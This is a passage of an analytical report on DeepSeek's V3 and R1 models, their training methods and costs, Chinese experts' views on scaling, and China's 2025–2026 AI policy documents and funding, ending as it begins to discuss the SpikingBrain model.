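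At about six operations per active parameter per token, V3's main training run took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as many, but the real saving is smaller because such a model would probably have been better than V3. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1, a Meta model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters. V3's base version beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests with about an eleventh as many active parameters.

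When a model is split into experts, some chips are overloaded and others sit idle if tokens keep going to the same few experts. Developers usually discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead made small adjustments to each expert's score, lowering the score when the expert had too much work and raising it when the expert had too little. The adjustments affected which experts were used but not how much weight their outputs got. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was travelling between them. This helped on the H800, whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 export rules.

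DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. These take half the memory and halve the data the chips must move, but they are rounded more coarsely. To keep the errors small, the engineers scaled numbers in small groups and regularly moved running totals to a part of the chip that adds more precisely. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that 8-bit training worked for such a large model.

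To make V3 cheaper to run, DeepSeek kept the compressed memory it had used in V2. With V3's dimensions, the standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek compressed these to 512 and added 64 that record the token's position, and the model reconstructs what it needs from them. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this reduces the memory needed from about 510 gigabytes to 9, less than 2% of the original size. The commonly quoted range of 5% to 13% compares V3 with other large models, many of which already store less than the standard design.

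#### Teaching the model to reason

DeepSeek then trained V3's base model to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a program rewards what works. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. For mathematics a program checked the final result, and for programming it ran the code against tests. It also checked that the answer had the right format. Each answer's score then depended on how it compared with the rest of its group:

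A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward, m the average reward of the 16 answers and s their standard deviation. Suppose that four answers are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change in one step. The older standard method trains a second network to predict how well an answer should do. DeepSeek used the group's average instead and saved the cost of that network.

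DeepSeek first used this method alone, on a model called R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning during this stage. The model learned to write longer solutions and check them because such solutions were more often right.

The step counts imply that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only about 200,000 different questions. The model had already learned from trillions of tokens, however, so this was not a case of "small data, big tasks". Liu of Microsoft Research Asia had suggested in 2017 that people might learn from a few examples because they have learned so many related tasks before, and R1-Zero fits that explanation well. The formula also requires a good starting model, because if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward and the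 model learns nothing. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* reports that participants in a private meeting of Chinese researchers and investors on 26 January 2025 made the same point, and added that the method suits mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with several thousand examples of readable reasoning, and alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It was behind o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and further behind on a test of factual knowledge (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China.

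### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated the cost figure that made it famous by multiplying the chip hours in a short table by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. It later used the same method for R1.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
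| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure is based on an assumed rent for the chips, not what the company spent on them, and it excludes salaries. Someone who already knew the method could therefore repeat V3's training once for roughly $5.6 million in chip rental. A company starting from nothing would need far more, because most of what it tried would fail. The R1 costs also exclude preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

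Commentators often compare this figure with much larger ones. Wu Wenjun and two colleagues at Beihang University, in *DeepSeek技术创新与通用人工智能发展趋势* (2025), list about $100 million for GPT-4o and $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They don't explain what those estimates cover, so V3's cost advantage may be smaller than it looks. They also list $7.8 million for a model with only 13 billion parameters from iFlytek, Liu Qingfeng's company. Small models can evidently cost more than V3 if the accounting is different or the training is less efficient.

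The number of hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses ordinary scaling formulas to estimate about 2.5 million hours for a model with V3's size and training data, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. If DeepSeek had found a way around the scaling laws, the formulas should have predicted a much larger number.

### Li Guojie before and after R1

Li Guojie, an academician at the Institute of Computing Technology, wrote about scaling and compute just before DeepSeek released V3 and again just after it released R1. His two articles show how DeepSeek changed the views of an influential expert who was neither selling large models nor trying to replace them.

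Li submitted *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology* (2025) on 15 December 2024. In it he called large models a historic breakthrough and suggested that they no longer merely parroted what they had stored but had formed a model of the world with some power to predict. Zhu had compared chatbots to parrots in 2017. Li also thought scaling might have reached a ceiling, because bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains and developers were running out of new text. But he pointed out that for years people had announced the end of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and some company had always found a way to extend it. He thought models might keep growing for several more years.

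Li wrote in December that solving the compute shortage was a precondition for progress. He wanted computers a thousand times as powerful and a thousand times as energy-efficient, along with research on algorithms and on computing with light, quantum effects and brain-like circuits. He also estimated that most computing centres serving companies used only 10% to 15% of their capacity, so raising utilisation from 15% to 45% would triple their useful output without any new chips. However, joining distant centres together would not help to train the largest models, because the chips training them must exchange results within milliseconds. This limits what the national computing network Sun had recommended could do.

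Li was much more confident in his essay on DeepSeek, submitted on 3 February 2025. He wrote that DeepSeek had broken two superstitions: that AI could advance only through high compute and high spending, and that a lead in chip manufacturing meant supremacy in AI. He argued that companies had inferred the scaling law from a few years of experience, so it was a bet for investors and, scientifically, a conjecture about a trend rather than a law like Newton's.

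Li's main evidence was how fast the resources needed for scaling were growing. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of parameters grew about tenfold, the number of chips 24-fold and the total computation almost 70-fold. He said no input could keep growing exponentially for long, and gave the speed of airliners and the clock speed of chips as examples of growth that had stopped. His numbers are consistent with the scaling formula, in which 70 times the compute lowers the loss by about 19%, but they show how much compute it takes to improve models this way. Moore's law, Li's own example from December, is the obvious exception to his rule, since it describes exponential growth that lasted for decades.

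His view of scaling had hardly changed since December. He wrote that there was "no basis" for saying it had ended. Artificial networks were still at least a hundred times simpler than the connections in the human brain, and only results could show whether further growth was worth the money. He thought the long wait for GPT-5 might be a sign of trouble, but OpenAI released it that August.

In December he had put the compute shortage first and looked mainly to better machines to end it, but by February he wanted China to pursue efficiency before raw computing power. That meant getting the most out of limited chips through algorithms and software while adding compute "rationally". He still thought chips mattered, and expected running models to need more compute than training them. He also noted that DeepSeek still relied partly on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and wanted a national effort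 to build something better.

Li overstated some of DeepSeek's achievements. He wrote that R1 had abandoned supervised training on examples, but only R1-Zero did. He also thought DeepSeek was building a general model by assembling many specialised experts, whereas OpenAI builds a general model and then specialises it. V3's experts specialise to some degree, but they are trained together inside one general model, so V3 offers little evidence for a separate route to AGI. To show how cheap AI could become, he cited s1, a reasoning model that Stanford researchers had trained on 16 H100s in 26 minutes for less than $50. That figure excluded the cost of the Alibaba model they started from and of the answers from Google's Gemini that they trained it on.

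Like Zhu, Li told his readers not to worry about being a few months behind the United States. He adapted Mao's maxim, changing "fight" to "do" (你做你的、我做我的), and said the competition should be over who finds the right direction for research. Zhu took this to mean leaving the large-model race, while Li saw it as a reason for confidence now that China was running alongside the leaders. Li still thought nobody knew the way to AGI, and he found the term too vague to be much use as a goal.

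### Wei Shaojun's warning

In September 2025, Wei Shaojun, another prominent adviser, said that copying the United States could be "lethal". Wei is a professor at Tsinghua University and a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. At a forum in Singapore, he criticised Asian countries for following the American practice of training large language models on graphics chips (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top China silicon figure calls on country to stop using Nvidia GPUs*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Insider Monkey's *Ditch NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) For Own Tech, Says Top Chinese Adviser* quotes him regretting that Asia was "emulating the US when it comes to developing algorithms and large models".

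Zhu could have made the same remarks, but Wei's remedy was a new kind of processor made specifically for training large language models. Such a chip would tie China more closely to large models, because a chip designed for one kind of calculation is less useful for others. GPUs are more flexible, so they are a better choice for a country that isn't sure which route will work. Wei gave no design for the new processor and admitted that China's chip industry was years behind those of the United States and Taiwan.

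He may also have wanted different algorithms. China might develop alternative routes in both chips and AI, according to a computer-generated digest published with Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025), an article based on the same speech. But the digest is not in Wei's own words, so it is poor evidence of what he thought about large models. His later statements are clearer. Geopolitechs reports in *Top Chinese chip expert* that in November he called computing power the most critical bottleneck in AI and said that foundation models, large models that serve many purposes, were moving the field from narrow towards general intelligence. He argued that Chinese factories could match Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips with much older 14-nanometre technology by combining memory and processing in one chip.

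By January 2026 Wei supported importing Nvidia's H200, according to Trivium China's *Semiconductor industry veteran supports H200 chip imports* (2026). This need not contradict his warning, since a country can buy foreign chips for today's models while developing its own for later ones. Wei represents the Chinese chip industry, so he had good reason to want China to develop its own. But his support for buying more of the equipment used on the American route suggests he did not think that imitating it was about to prove fatal.

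### What DeepSeek proved

Some Chinese experts concluded that good engineering could overcome the American lead in compute. Wu Yanjun, a deputy director of the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made this case in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development* (2025). He wrote that DeepSeek had used software to make up for shortcomings in hardware (以软补硬), brought the scaling law to a turning point and opened a breach in the "high wall" of expensive compute. As an example of what software can do, he cited an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which multiplying two large tables of numbers took more than seven hours with a Python program and 0.41 seconds with the fastest version, which was more than 60,000 times faster.

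That example exaggerates what is left to gain. AI laboratories don't do their heavy calculations in plain Python, and the fastest program in the experiment already ran at 40% of the machine's theoretical peak. Better programming of the same calculation could make that program at most two and a half times as fast. Savings like DeepSeek's choice of experts come from doing a different and smaller calculation, and nobody knows how many more of those remain to be found.

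Others concluded almost the opposite, that DeepSeek had confirmed the value of large models and that China was still short of chips. The participants in the January meeting said that V3 and R1 still largely followed the scaling laws and that they knew of no measurements that contradicted this. They estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, and thought it might achieve even more with 100,000 or 200,000 chips. Liang had said much the same about his own company in 2024. Even Wu Yanjun listed the limits on Nvidia's supply and the dominance of CUDA among the main obstacles to Chinese self-reliance in AI.

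Both conclusions are partly right, because they answer different questions. V3 used 2,048 chips that the US government had meant to be inferior, yet it performed about as well as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, released some seven months earlier. This counts against the claim, used to argue for a different route, that a follower building large models must stay far behind. If China can stay within months of the leaders, the chip shortage is a weak reason to abandon large models. But V3's performance does not show that China could take the lead. Nor does it answer Zhu's scientific objection that large models cannot reach AGI, however cheaply anyone builds them.

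DeepSeek also benefited from following OpenAI, which had previewed o1 months before R1. The January participants estimated that a follower needs about a tenth of the compute of the laboratory that goes first. The leader has to train many models to find out what works, whereas the follower knows that a solution exists and roughly what it looks like. The participants thought a laboratory with only 100 chips would run experiments too slowly to make progress, and that above that threshold more chips did not guarantee better ideas. But a country that tries to discover the next method itself, as both Zhu and Liang wanted China to do, loses much of the follower's advantage in compute.

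Richer rivals can also copy DeepSeek's savings, because it published its methods and its models' parameters. The January participants said that any method DeepSeek published could help closed laboratories cut their own costs, and they had heard that Meta was already reproducing its work. Once rivals have the same methods, they regain the full advantage of their lead in hardware.

However, rivals may be slow to copy DeepSeek's tricks. The participants thought that large companies cared more about speed than savings, and that some of the tricks might be less stable on bigger clusters. Publishing also helped Chinese chipmakers, a benefit largely separate from the race for the best model. They could not adapt their hardware to OpenAI's closed models, but Wu Yanjun reported that Huawei, Cambricon and others quickly got DeepSeek's models running on their chips. A popular free model gives these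 companies a reason to improve their software, which Sun had named as one of China's main weaknesses.

DeepSeek's efficiency did not remove the demand for compute, partly because reasoning models add to it. R1 may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Wu Wenjun and colleagues thought simply enlarging models was not a sustainable path to AGI and expected progress to come from further training after the main run and from giving models more time on each question. Both methods use chips, and a company with more chips can run more attempts or let each one run longer.

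V3 also provides little evidence about the later export controls. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the rules changed in October 2023. Chinese companies training newer models had to find chips under the stricter rules, and some went abroad. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported on 27 November, ten months after R1, that Alibaba and ByteDance were among those training their models in data centres in Southeast Asia. By July 2026 companies were replacing Nvidia's advanced chips with Chinese ones, as Gao (2026) reported in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*, but they were still buying chips for large models.

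## April 2025 to March 2026: what central policy said and funded

Between April 2025 and March 2026, China's leaders set out their plans for AI in three texts: the official summary of a Politburo study session, a State Council policy called "AI+", and the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. All three came after DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could stay close to the leading AI developers using large models and weaker chips. The texts are better evidence of what the state wanted than any scientist's proposal, because ministries and provinces have to act on them.

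### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. ChinaTalk describes these sessions as regular two-hour meetings on a topic the general secretary considers a priority, and says the summary of this one is among Xi Jinping's very few direct statements on AI.

Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum run by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, calls him an "old-school machine learning researcher" with a background in computer vision and pattern recognition. The contributor takes the choice of speaker as a sign that recent developments, such as large language models, did not especially interest the Politburo. Zheng's background is weak evidence for this, since Tan Tieniu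 also came from computer vision and in 2018 told legislators about the theories that might follow deep learning. The state news agency's summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), mentions that Zheng made suggestions to the Politburo but does not include them.

Xi said that China had to face the gaps in its AI head-on and make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to gain the advantage. He then asked for a concentrated effort to master high-end chips and basic software, so that China would control its own AI hardware and software (自主可控), and for national planning of computing infrastructure. A supporter of Zhu Songchun could quote the remark about basic theory as a call for new principles. In Xinhua's summary, however, Xi treated chips as something China must learn to make and never suggested that it could manage with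 fewer.

Some of Xi's phrases sound closer to the argument for a different route than they are. He wanted AI to lead a "paradigm shift in scientific research", meaning that scientists should use AI to work in new ways, not that AI itself needed a new paradigm. He also called for the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), in which the state concentrates people and money on a chosen technology. Zhu had asked for that kind of mobilisation in 2023, but in the Chinese summary Xi combines it with self-reliance (自立自强) and a focus on applications (突出应用导向), and mentions neither AGI nor large models.

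Xi did not mention American export controls either, though Washington had restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China earlier that month. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, described his remarks on self-reliance as more bad news for Nvidia in China.

Four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai incubator where more than 100 companies work on large models, according to Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025). Officials and investors watch where Xi goes, so the visit was a clearer endorsement of large models than anything in the summary.

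### "Multiple paths" in the "AI+" Opinions

The main AI policy of 2025 was the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), completed on 21 August and published on 26 August. It is usually called the "AI+" Opinions, but "opinions" of this kind are instructions to ministries and provincial governments.

Most of the instructions are about using AI in science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The State Council wanted more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It did not explain how to measure adoption. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, treats the targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts.

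The passage on routes is in item 7, the first of eight items on the foundations that all these uses need. The State Council promises there to "support technical exploration along multiple paths and innovation in the basic architecture of models" (支持多路径技术探索和模型基础架构创新).

The rest of the item suggests a narrower meaning. Its heading is about improving the basic capabilities of models, and it also calls for more efficient ways to train and run them and better ways to assess them. A company looking for a successor to the Transformer would fit this description. A laboratory building spiking networks might also fit, but the State Council did not mention brain-inspired or embodied AI anywhere in the Opinions. Beijing's city government had been more specific in 2023, when it listed general intelligent agents, embodied AI and brain-inspired AI by name.

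The State Council document also does not use the term 通用人工智能 (AGI). Wu Zhaohui had applied the phrase "multiple paths" to AGI in 2024, but the State Council used it without specifying a goal.

The State Council was more specific in item 9, where it supported an intensive effort on AI chips and the software that makes them usable, and wanted very large computing clusters built sooner. In item 12 it encouraged researchers to explore the "uncharted territories" (无人区) of AI, which would suit Zhu, but this item is about recruiting and rewarding talent. In item 13 it promised more public money for AI, without giving an amount.

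The Opinions did not mention the chip controls, either as a reason for exploring several paths or in the request for Chinese chips. They gave economic and social reasons for the policy as a whole, above all higher productivity.

The government planned for individual industries to use large models. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* is a national policy for factories. CSET, which translated it, notes in its introduction that the policy has unusually detailed plans for using large models in fields such as aerospace, drugs and semiconductors, and that it emphasizes agents.

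### The wording of the Five-Year Plan

The NPC adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). ChatGPT and the general chip controls both arrived between the two plans, so comparing the plans cannot separate their effects.

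The government took much of the plan's AI language from the Opinions, sometimes word for word, but changed several phrases about routes and computing.

| Subject | "AI+" Opinions, August 2025 | Five-Year Plan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | 支持多路径技术探索 (support technical exploration along multiple paths) | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 (explore development paths for AGI) |
| Design of models | 模型基础架构创新 (innovation in basic model architecture) | 模型架构改进、算法优化 (improvement of model architecture, optimisation of algorithms) |
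| Efficiency | 加快研究更加高效的模型训练和推理方法 (speed up research on more efficient ways to train and run models) | The same words |
| Chips | 支持人工智能芯片攻坚创新 (support an intensive effort on AI chips) | 研制高性能人工智能芯片 (develop high-performance AI chips) |
| Very large computing clusters | 加快技术突破和工程落地 (speed up technical breakthroughs and construction) | 论证建设 (study the case for building them) |

The AGI phrase is the second half of a sentence in chapter 12, which covers the supply of compute, algorithms and data. The first half encourages work on agents, embodied AI, models that handle several kinds of data, and swarm intelligence, in which many systems act together. The government did not define AGI, set a date for it or put anyone in charge of it.

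The word 路径 in the phrase about AGI can equally mean one path or several, because Chinese nouns do not normally show number. English translations usually have "paths" or "pathways", which suggests several. Elsewhere, the planners explicitly asked for "diverse technical routes" (多元技术路线) in future industries, a group that includes embodied AI and quantum technology, and for tests of "multiple technical paths" (多技术路径) in nuclear fusion. The phrase about AGI has no such word. "Explore" implies that nobody has settled on a route, but one can infer little more from the grammar.

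The next sentence calls for developing general large models (通用大模型) and specialised industry models in parallel. An industry model is usually an adapted large model, so the sentence is mostly about dividing effort between two kinds of large model and gives little support for replacing them.

"AGI" is the better translation of 通用人工智能 in the plan, although the writer Johanna Costigan argues in the DigiChina forum that it means "general-purpose" AI. The plan's next sentence uses a separate term for general-purpose large models. The planners would also have had little reason to explore paths towards general-purpose AI when Chinese companies were already selling it.

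#### Brain-inspired and embodied AI

The plan's most direct support for an alternative route to AGI is in Box 8, which lists frontier research. The fifth entry, on brain science, ends with a promise to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" (构建类脑通用智能系统). The phrase is easy to miss because a search for the usual Chinese term for AI will not find it. Costigan considers the phrase in chapter 12 the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI, but this one is arguably closer, and it uses a stronger verb, "build", where chapter 12 has "explore".

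The government did not specify this system's size, capabilities or deadline. The rest of the entry is mainly about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases. AI has its own entry at the top of the box, which covers chips and basic software first, then new model architectures. Brain-inspired general intelligence therefore looks like a research project within neuroscience, separate from the main AI programme. The state had supported such research since its 2017 plan, so the chip shortage isn't needed to explain why it appears in 2026.

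Embodied AI gets more attention, as a future industry and in its own entry in Box 3. The government wanted training grounds for robots, practice that combines real and simulated settings, and models that unite a robot's "cerebrum and cerebellum", roughly its planning and its control of movement. Humanoid robots were among the intended products. Zhu also wants AI to learn through a body, but from little data, whereas a national set of training grounds would give robots a great deal of practice. A company that puts a large model in a robot could apply for this support as easily as BIGAI could.

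#### Chips and the freedom to choose a route

The plan's language on chips is much stronger. In chapter 8, the government promised "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in important technologies, and listed integrated circuits first. Box 3 also begins with chips. It covers better factories for advanced chips, high-performance processors, dense memory, and designs that combine memory with processing (存算一体), the approach that Wei Shaojun had recommended in November 2025.

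Some general rules on research may matter more to supporters of other routes than the phrase about AGI. The government said it would find new ways to select and fund projects on which experts disagree (非共识项目). It also promised to increase the number and share of original, disruptive projects in national programmes, and to give scientists more say over their technical routes. A small group with an unpopular theory of intelligence could benefit, though it would have to compete with physicists and biologists for the money.

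The government will also give leading companies more autonomy to choose technical routes in state-funded projects, as Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, points out in the DigiChina forum. China's leading AI companies have mostly chosen large models, so this change will probably bring more public money to the route that already dominates.

### Caution, commitment or diffusion

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reads the plan as cautious about AGI and open to several kinds of technology. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), it argues convincingly that "exploring pathways" implies neither a near date for AGI nor confidence in any one way of getting there. Concordia also cites the sentence about general and industry models as evidence that Beijing is not relying only on scaling, but this is weaker evidence because both kinds are usually large models.

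Others attach more importance to the mention of AGI itself. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the 15th Five-Year Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan uses the same Chinese term, so this is true only if one translates the disputed phrase there as "general-purpose AI". In 2025, Matthew Johnson went further and called AGI central to Beijing's strategy.

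The mention of AGI in the Five-Year Plan has some importance, because officials throughout the country use the plan to justify budgets and projects, but it is only half a sentence long. Costigan notes that Premier Li Qiang left AGI out of his work report that month, which set the tasks for 2026. She concludes that the leadership sees AGI as a worthwhile longer-term goal for researchers but does not want companies to pursue it to the exclusion of everything else.

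On a third reading, the policy is mainly about spreading AI through the economy. Arcesati expected this, along with a drive for self-reliance in chips, before the NPC adopted the plan, and the final text confirmed it. The plan has a chapter on applying AI and related digital technology, from factories and farms to hospitals and government offices. Analysts disagree about its tone partly because they are looking at different things. Chorzempa finds military metaphors and constant calls to "accelerate", while Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, finds the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had produced seven of the world's 28 smartest language models. The government was enthusiastic about using AI but said very little about how capable it might become.

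These readings are hard to separate because a government that wanted to reach AGI through large models would start by paying for chips, computing clusters, data and better training methods, and so would one that only wanted cheap AI in every factory. The wording of the plan therefore cannot settle how much the leaders want AGI. A deadline, a budget or an organisation in charge would be better evidence, but the plan attaches none of these to the AGI phrase. The state may also run programmes that it does not publish.

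It is easier to judge how much they want a different route, because abandoning large models would require other kinds of data, other tests and probably other machines. The plan has a few lines about these and several pages about everything else.

### The money

Neither the Opinions nor the plan's technology chapters divide funding among routes to AGI. The amounts officials and analysts give cover very different things, and only one is for a specific part of the AI programme.

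| Item | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional chip subsidies | Up to 500 billion yuan | Semiconductor companies; planned, not yet spent | Arcesati, citing Bloomberg |
| Loans to small and medium technology firms, end of 2025 | 3.63 trillion yuan | All technologies; borrowers must repay | DigiChina |
| National research and development, 2025 | About 3.9 trillion yuan | All fields, public and private | Calculated from the 15th Five-Year Plan |
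| Output of AI-related industries, 2030 | More than 10 trillion yuan | A projection of production, not a budget | *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* |

Research spending is 2.8% of China's national output of 140 trillion yuan. The government wants this spending to grow by more than 7% a year after inflation, which would bring it to at least 5.5 trillion yuan in 2030 at constant prices. It also promised to give basic research a noticeably larger share. Both changes could benefit work on other routes to AGI, but they could also benefit unrelated fields such as cancer research.

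The chip subsidies equal about an eighth of China's total spending on research and development in 2025. They support more than large models, because chips also go into cars, phones and weapons, and a brain-inspired system needs hardware too. But Arcesati names Huawei and Cambricon among the companies that can expect help, and both make processors that Chinese developers use to train and run large models.

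Much of the state's support takes forms other than grants, several of which Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes in the DigiChina forum. The finance ministry proposed that officials discount the price of Chinese products by 20% when comparing bids, so a Chinese server priced at 120,000 yuan would count as 96,000 and beat a foreign one at 100,000. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. The plan adds government purchases of computing services and support for renting compute.

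Companies responded by investing in the same things. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design, and more than 400 customers use its clusters of Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its GLM models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon, partly because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Investors were also funding the established route and its hardware. In the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society lists recent and planned stock-market flotations by four designers of AI chips (Biren, Moore Threads, Iluvatar and Enflame) and three developers of large models (Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot).

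A proper comparison would also need the budgets of BIGAI, the brain-inspired laboratories and the embodied AI programmes, which Arcesati, Triolo and Sun do not give. A rough calculation shows the scale. BIGAI planned to employ a thousand researchers. Assuming each cost a million yuan a year, including equipment, the institute would spend a billion yuan a year, and the planned chip subsidies could fund it for 500 years. BIGAI is only one institute, but China could have dozens like it and still spend far more on chips.

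Embodied AI is the most likely exception, because it is supported by industrial policy as well as research funds. It would also be the hardest to classify, because a humanoid robot controlled by a large model could be counted with the alternatives or with the large models, and the choice could change the total considerably.

### Which view the government took

The documents fit the efficiency view better than the other two. The government called for more efficient training in identical words in August and March, and it took specific measures to support pooling and sharing compute. It did not ask anyone to stop or slow the development of large models, so these texts do not support the replacement view, regardless of Zhu's standing.

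Central policy partly fits the portfolio view. Beijing funds brain-inspired research, gives embodied AI a prominent place and leaves the route to AGI open. But the available evidence suggests that the alternatives together get less funding than large models. Wu Zhaohui's 2024 description of large models as the mainstream route is still fair.

None of the three views includes the drive for Chinese chips, the most expensive known item. Sun Ninghui had recommended this drive to legislators in 2024.

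In the three texts, the government did not cite the chip controls as a reason for exploring other routes. In the opening chapter of the Five-Year Plan, it complained of protectionism, "hegemonism" and fiercer rivalry between great powers. In chapter 8, it linked the effort on chips and other core technologies to weak points in China's supply chains. It gave no such reason for exploring paths to AGI or building a brain-inspired system.

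Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the controls behind the part of the plan that deals with using computers efficiently. In the DigiChina forum, she points to a national network that sends work to idle data centres, tighter central control over where local governments build, and a push to move organisations onto shared cloud services. By one measure, about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, against roughly 60% in the United States, so many scarce chips sit in small, poorly used installations. Schaefer argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering but can do a lot to reduce waste.

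This is her inference, since the planners did not cite the controls as their reason. They also had a financial reason to act, because local governments had built data centres to meet official targets, often without enough demand or electricity. The controls probably made this problem more urgent.

Miao Wei, a former industry minister who sits on the CPPCC's Standing Committee, explicitly linked Chinese policy to foreign pressure in a long *People's Daily* article on 11 March 2026, which a newsletter translated as *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). He wrote that chips from Huawei and Cambricon were easing the "chokepoint" (卡脖子) pressure on China, and that engineers were making up for weaker chips by connecting more than ten thousand of them in a cluster. He called generative AI "an important step" towards AGI and praised DeepSeek for its efficiency.

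Miao put China's total computing power for AI in 2025 at more than 1,590 exaflops, or 1.59 × 10^21 operations a second. At that speed, the machines could in theory have done the calculations to train DeepSeek's V3 in about 35 minutes. In practice they are too far apart to train one model together, the limit Li Guojie had described, and large clusters solve only part of that problem.

Miao also believed that China and the United States were on different paths. He thought the Chinese path consisted of open models, wide use in industry and clusters of domestic chips. He said building such clusters suited China's national conditions (符合我国国情), nearly the same phrase Zhu had used in 2024 to describe his own preferred path.

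## 2024 to 2026: what the alternative systems have shown

Only working systems can show whether another route to AGI needs less compute. By 2026 China had several candidates: a language model with features borrowed from the brain, a chip that computes with light, a virtual child, and thousands of humanoid robots. Their developers hope to save compute in different ways, and some have measured much more than others. Several also depend on the large models or American chips they might be expected to replace.

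### SpikingBrain

The best-documented candidate comes from the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Xu Bo, who had wanted to bring large models closer to biology, was one of the two supervisors. The co-authors included engineers from the Chinese chipmaker MetaX.

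The main saving comes from a change to attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the ones before it. An ordinary Transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons and a text of 10,000 takes about 50 million, so ten times the text means a hundred times the work. SpikingBrain mostly uses linear attention, which replaces these comparisons with a running summary:

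S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t)ᵀ v(t)

o(t) = q(t) S(t)

Here k(t) is a list of numbers that describes what token t is about, v(t) is the information the token carries, q(t) specifies what to retrieve from the summary S, and o(t) is what is retrieved. S stays the same size however long the text gets, so each new token takes the same amount of computation, and the total grows in proportion to the length of the text.

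A fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long document, so the 7-billion-parameter model alternates linear attention with layers that make exact comparisons, but only with the last 4,000 or so tokens. The 76-billion-parameter model also keeps full attention in four of its 28 layers. Like DeepSeek's V3, it is a mixture-of-experts model, and it uses about 12 billion of its parameters for each token.

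Linear attention, which Pan and colleagues compare to human memory, came from machine-learning research, and Nvidia has built models with similar fixed-size memories without copying the brain. The term "brain-inspired" fits the spikes better than it fits linear attention.

#### How the spikes work

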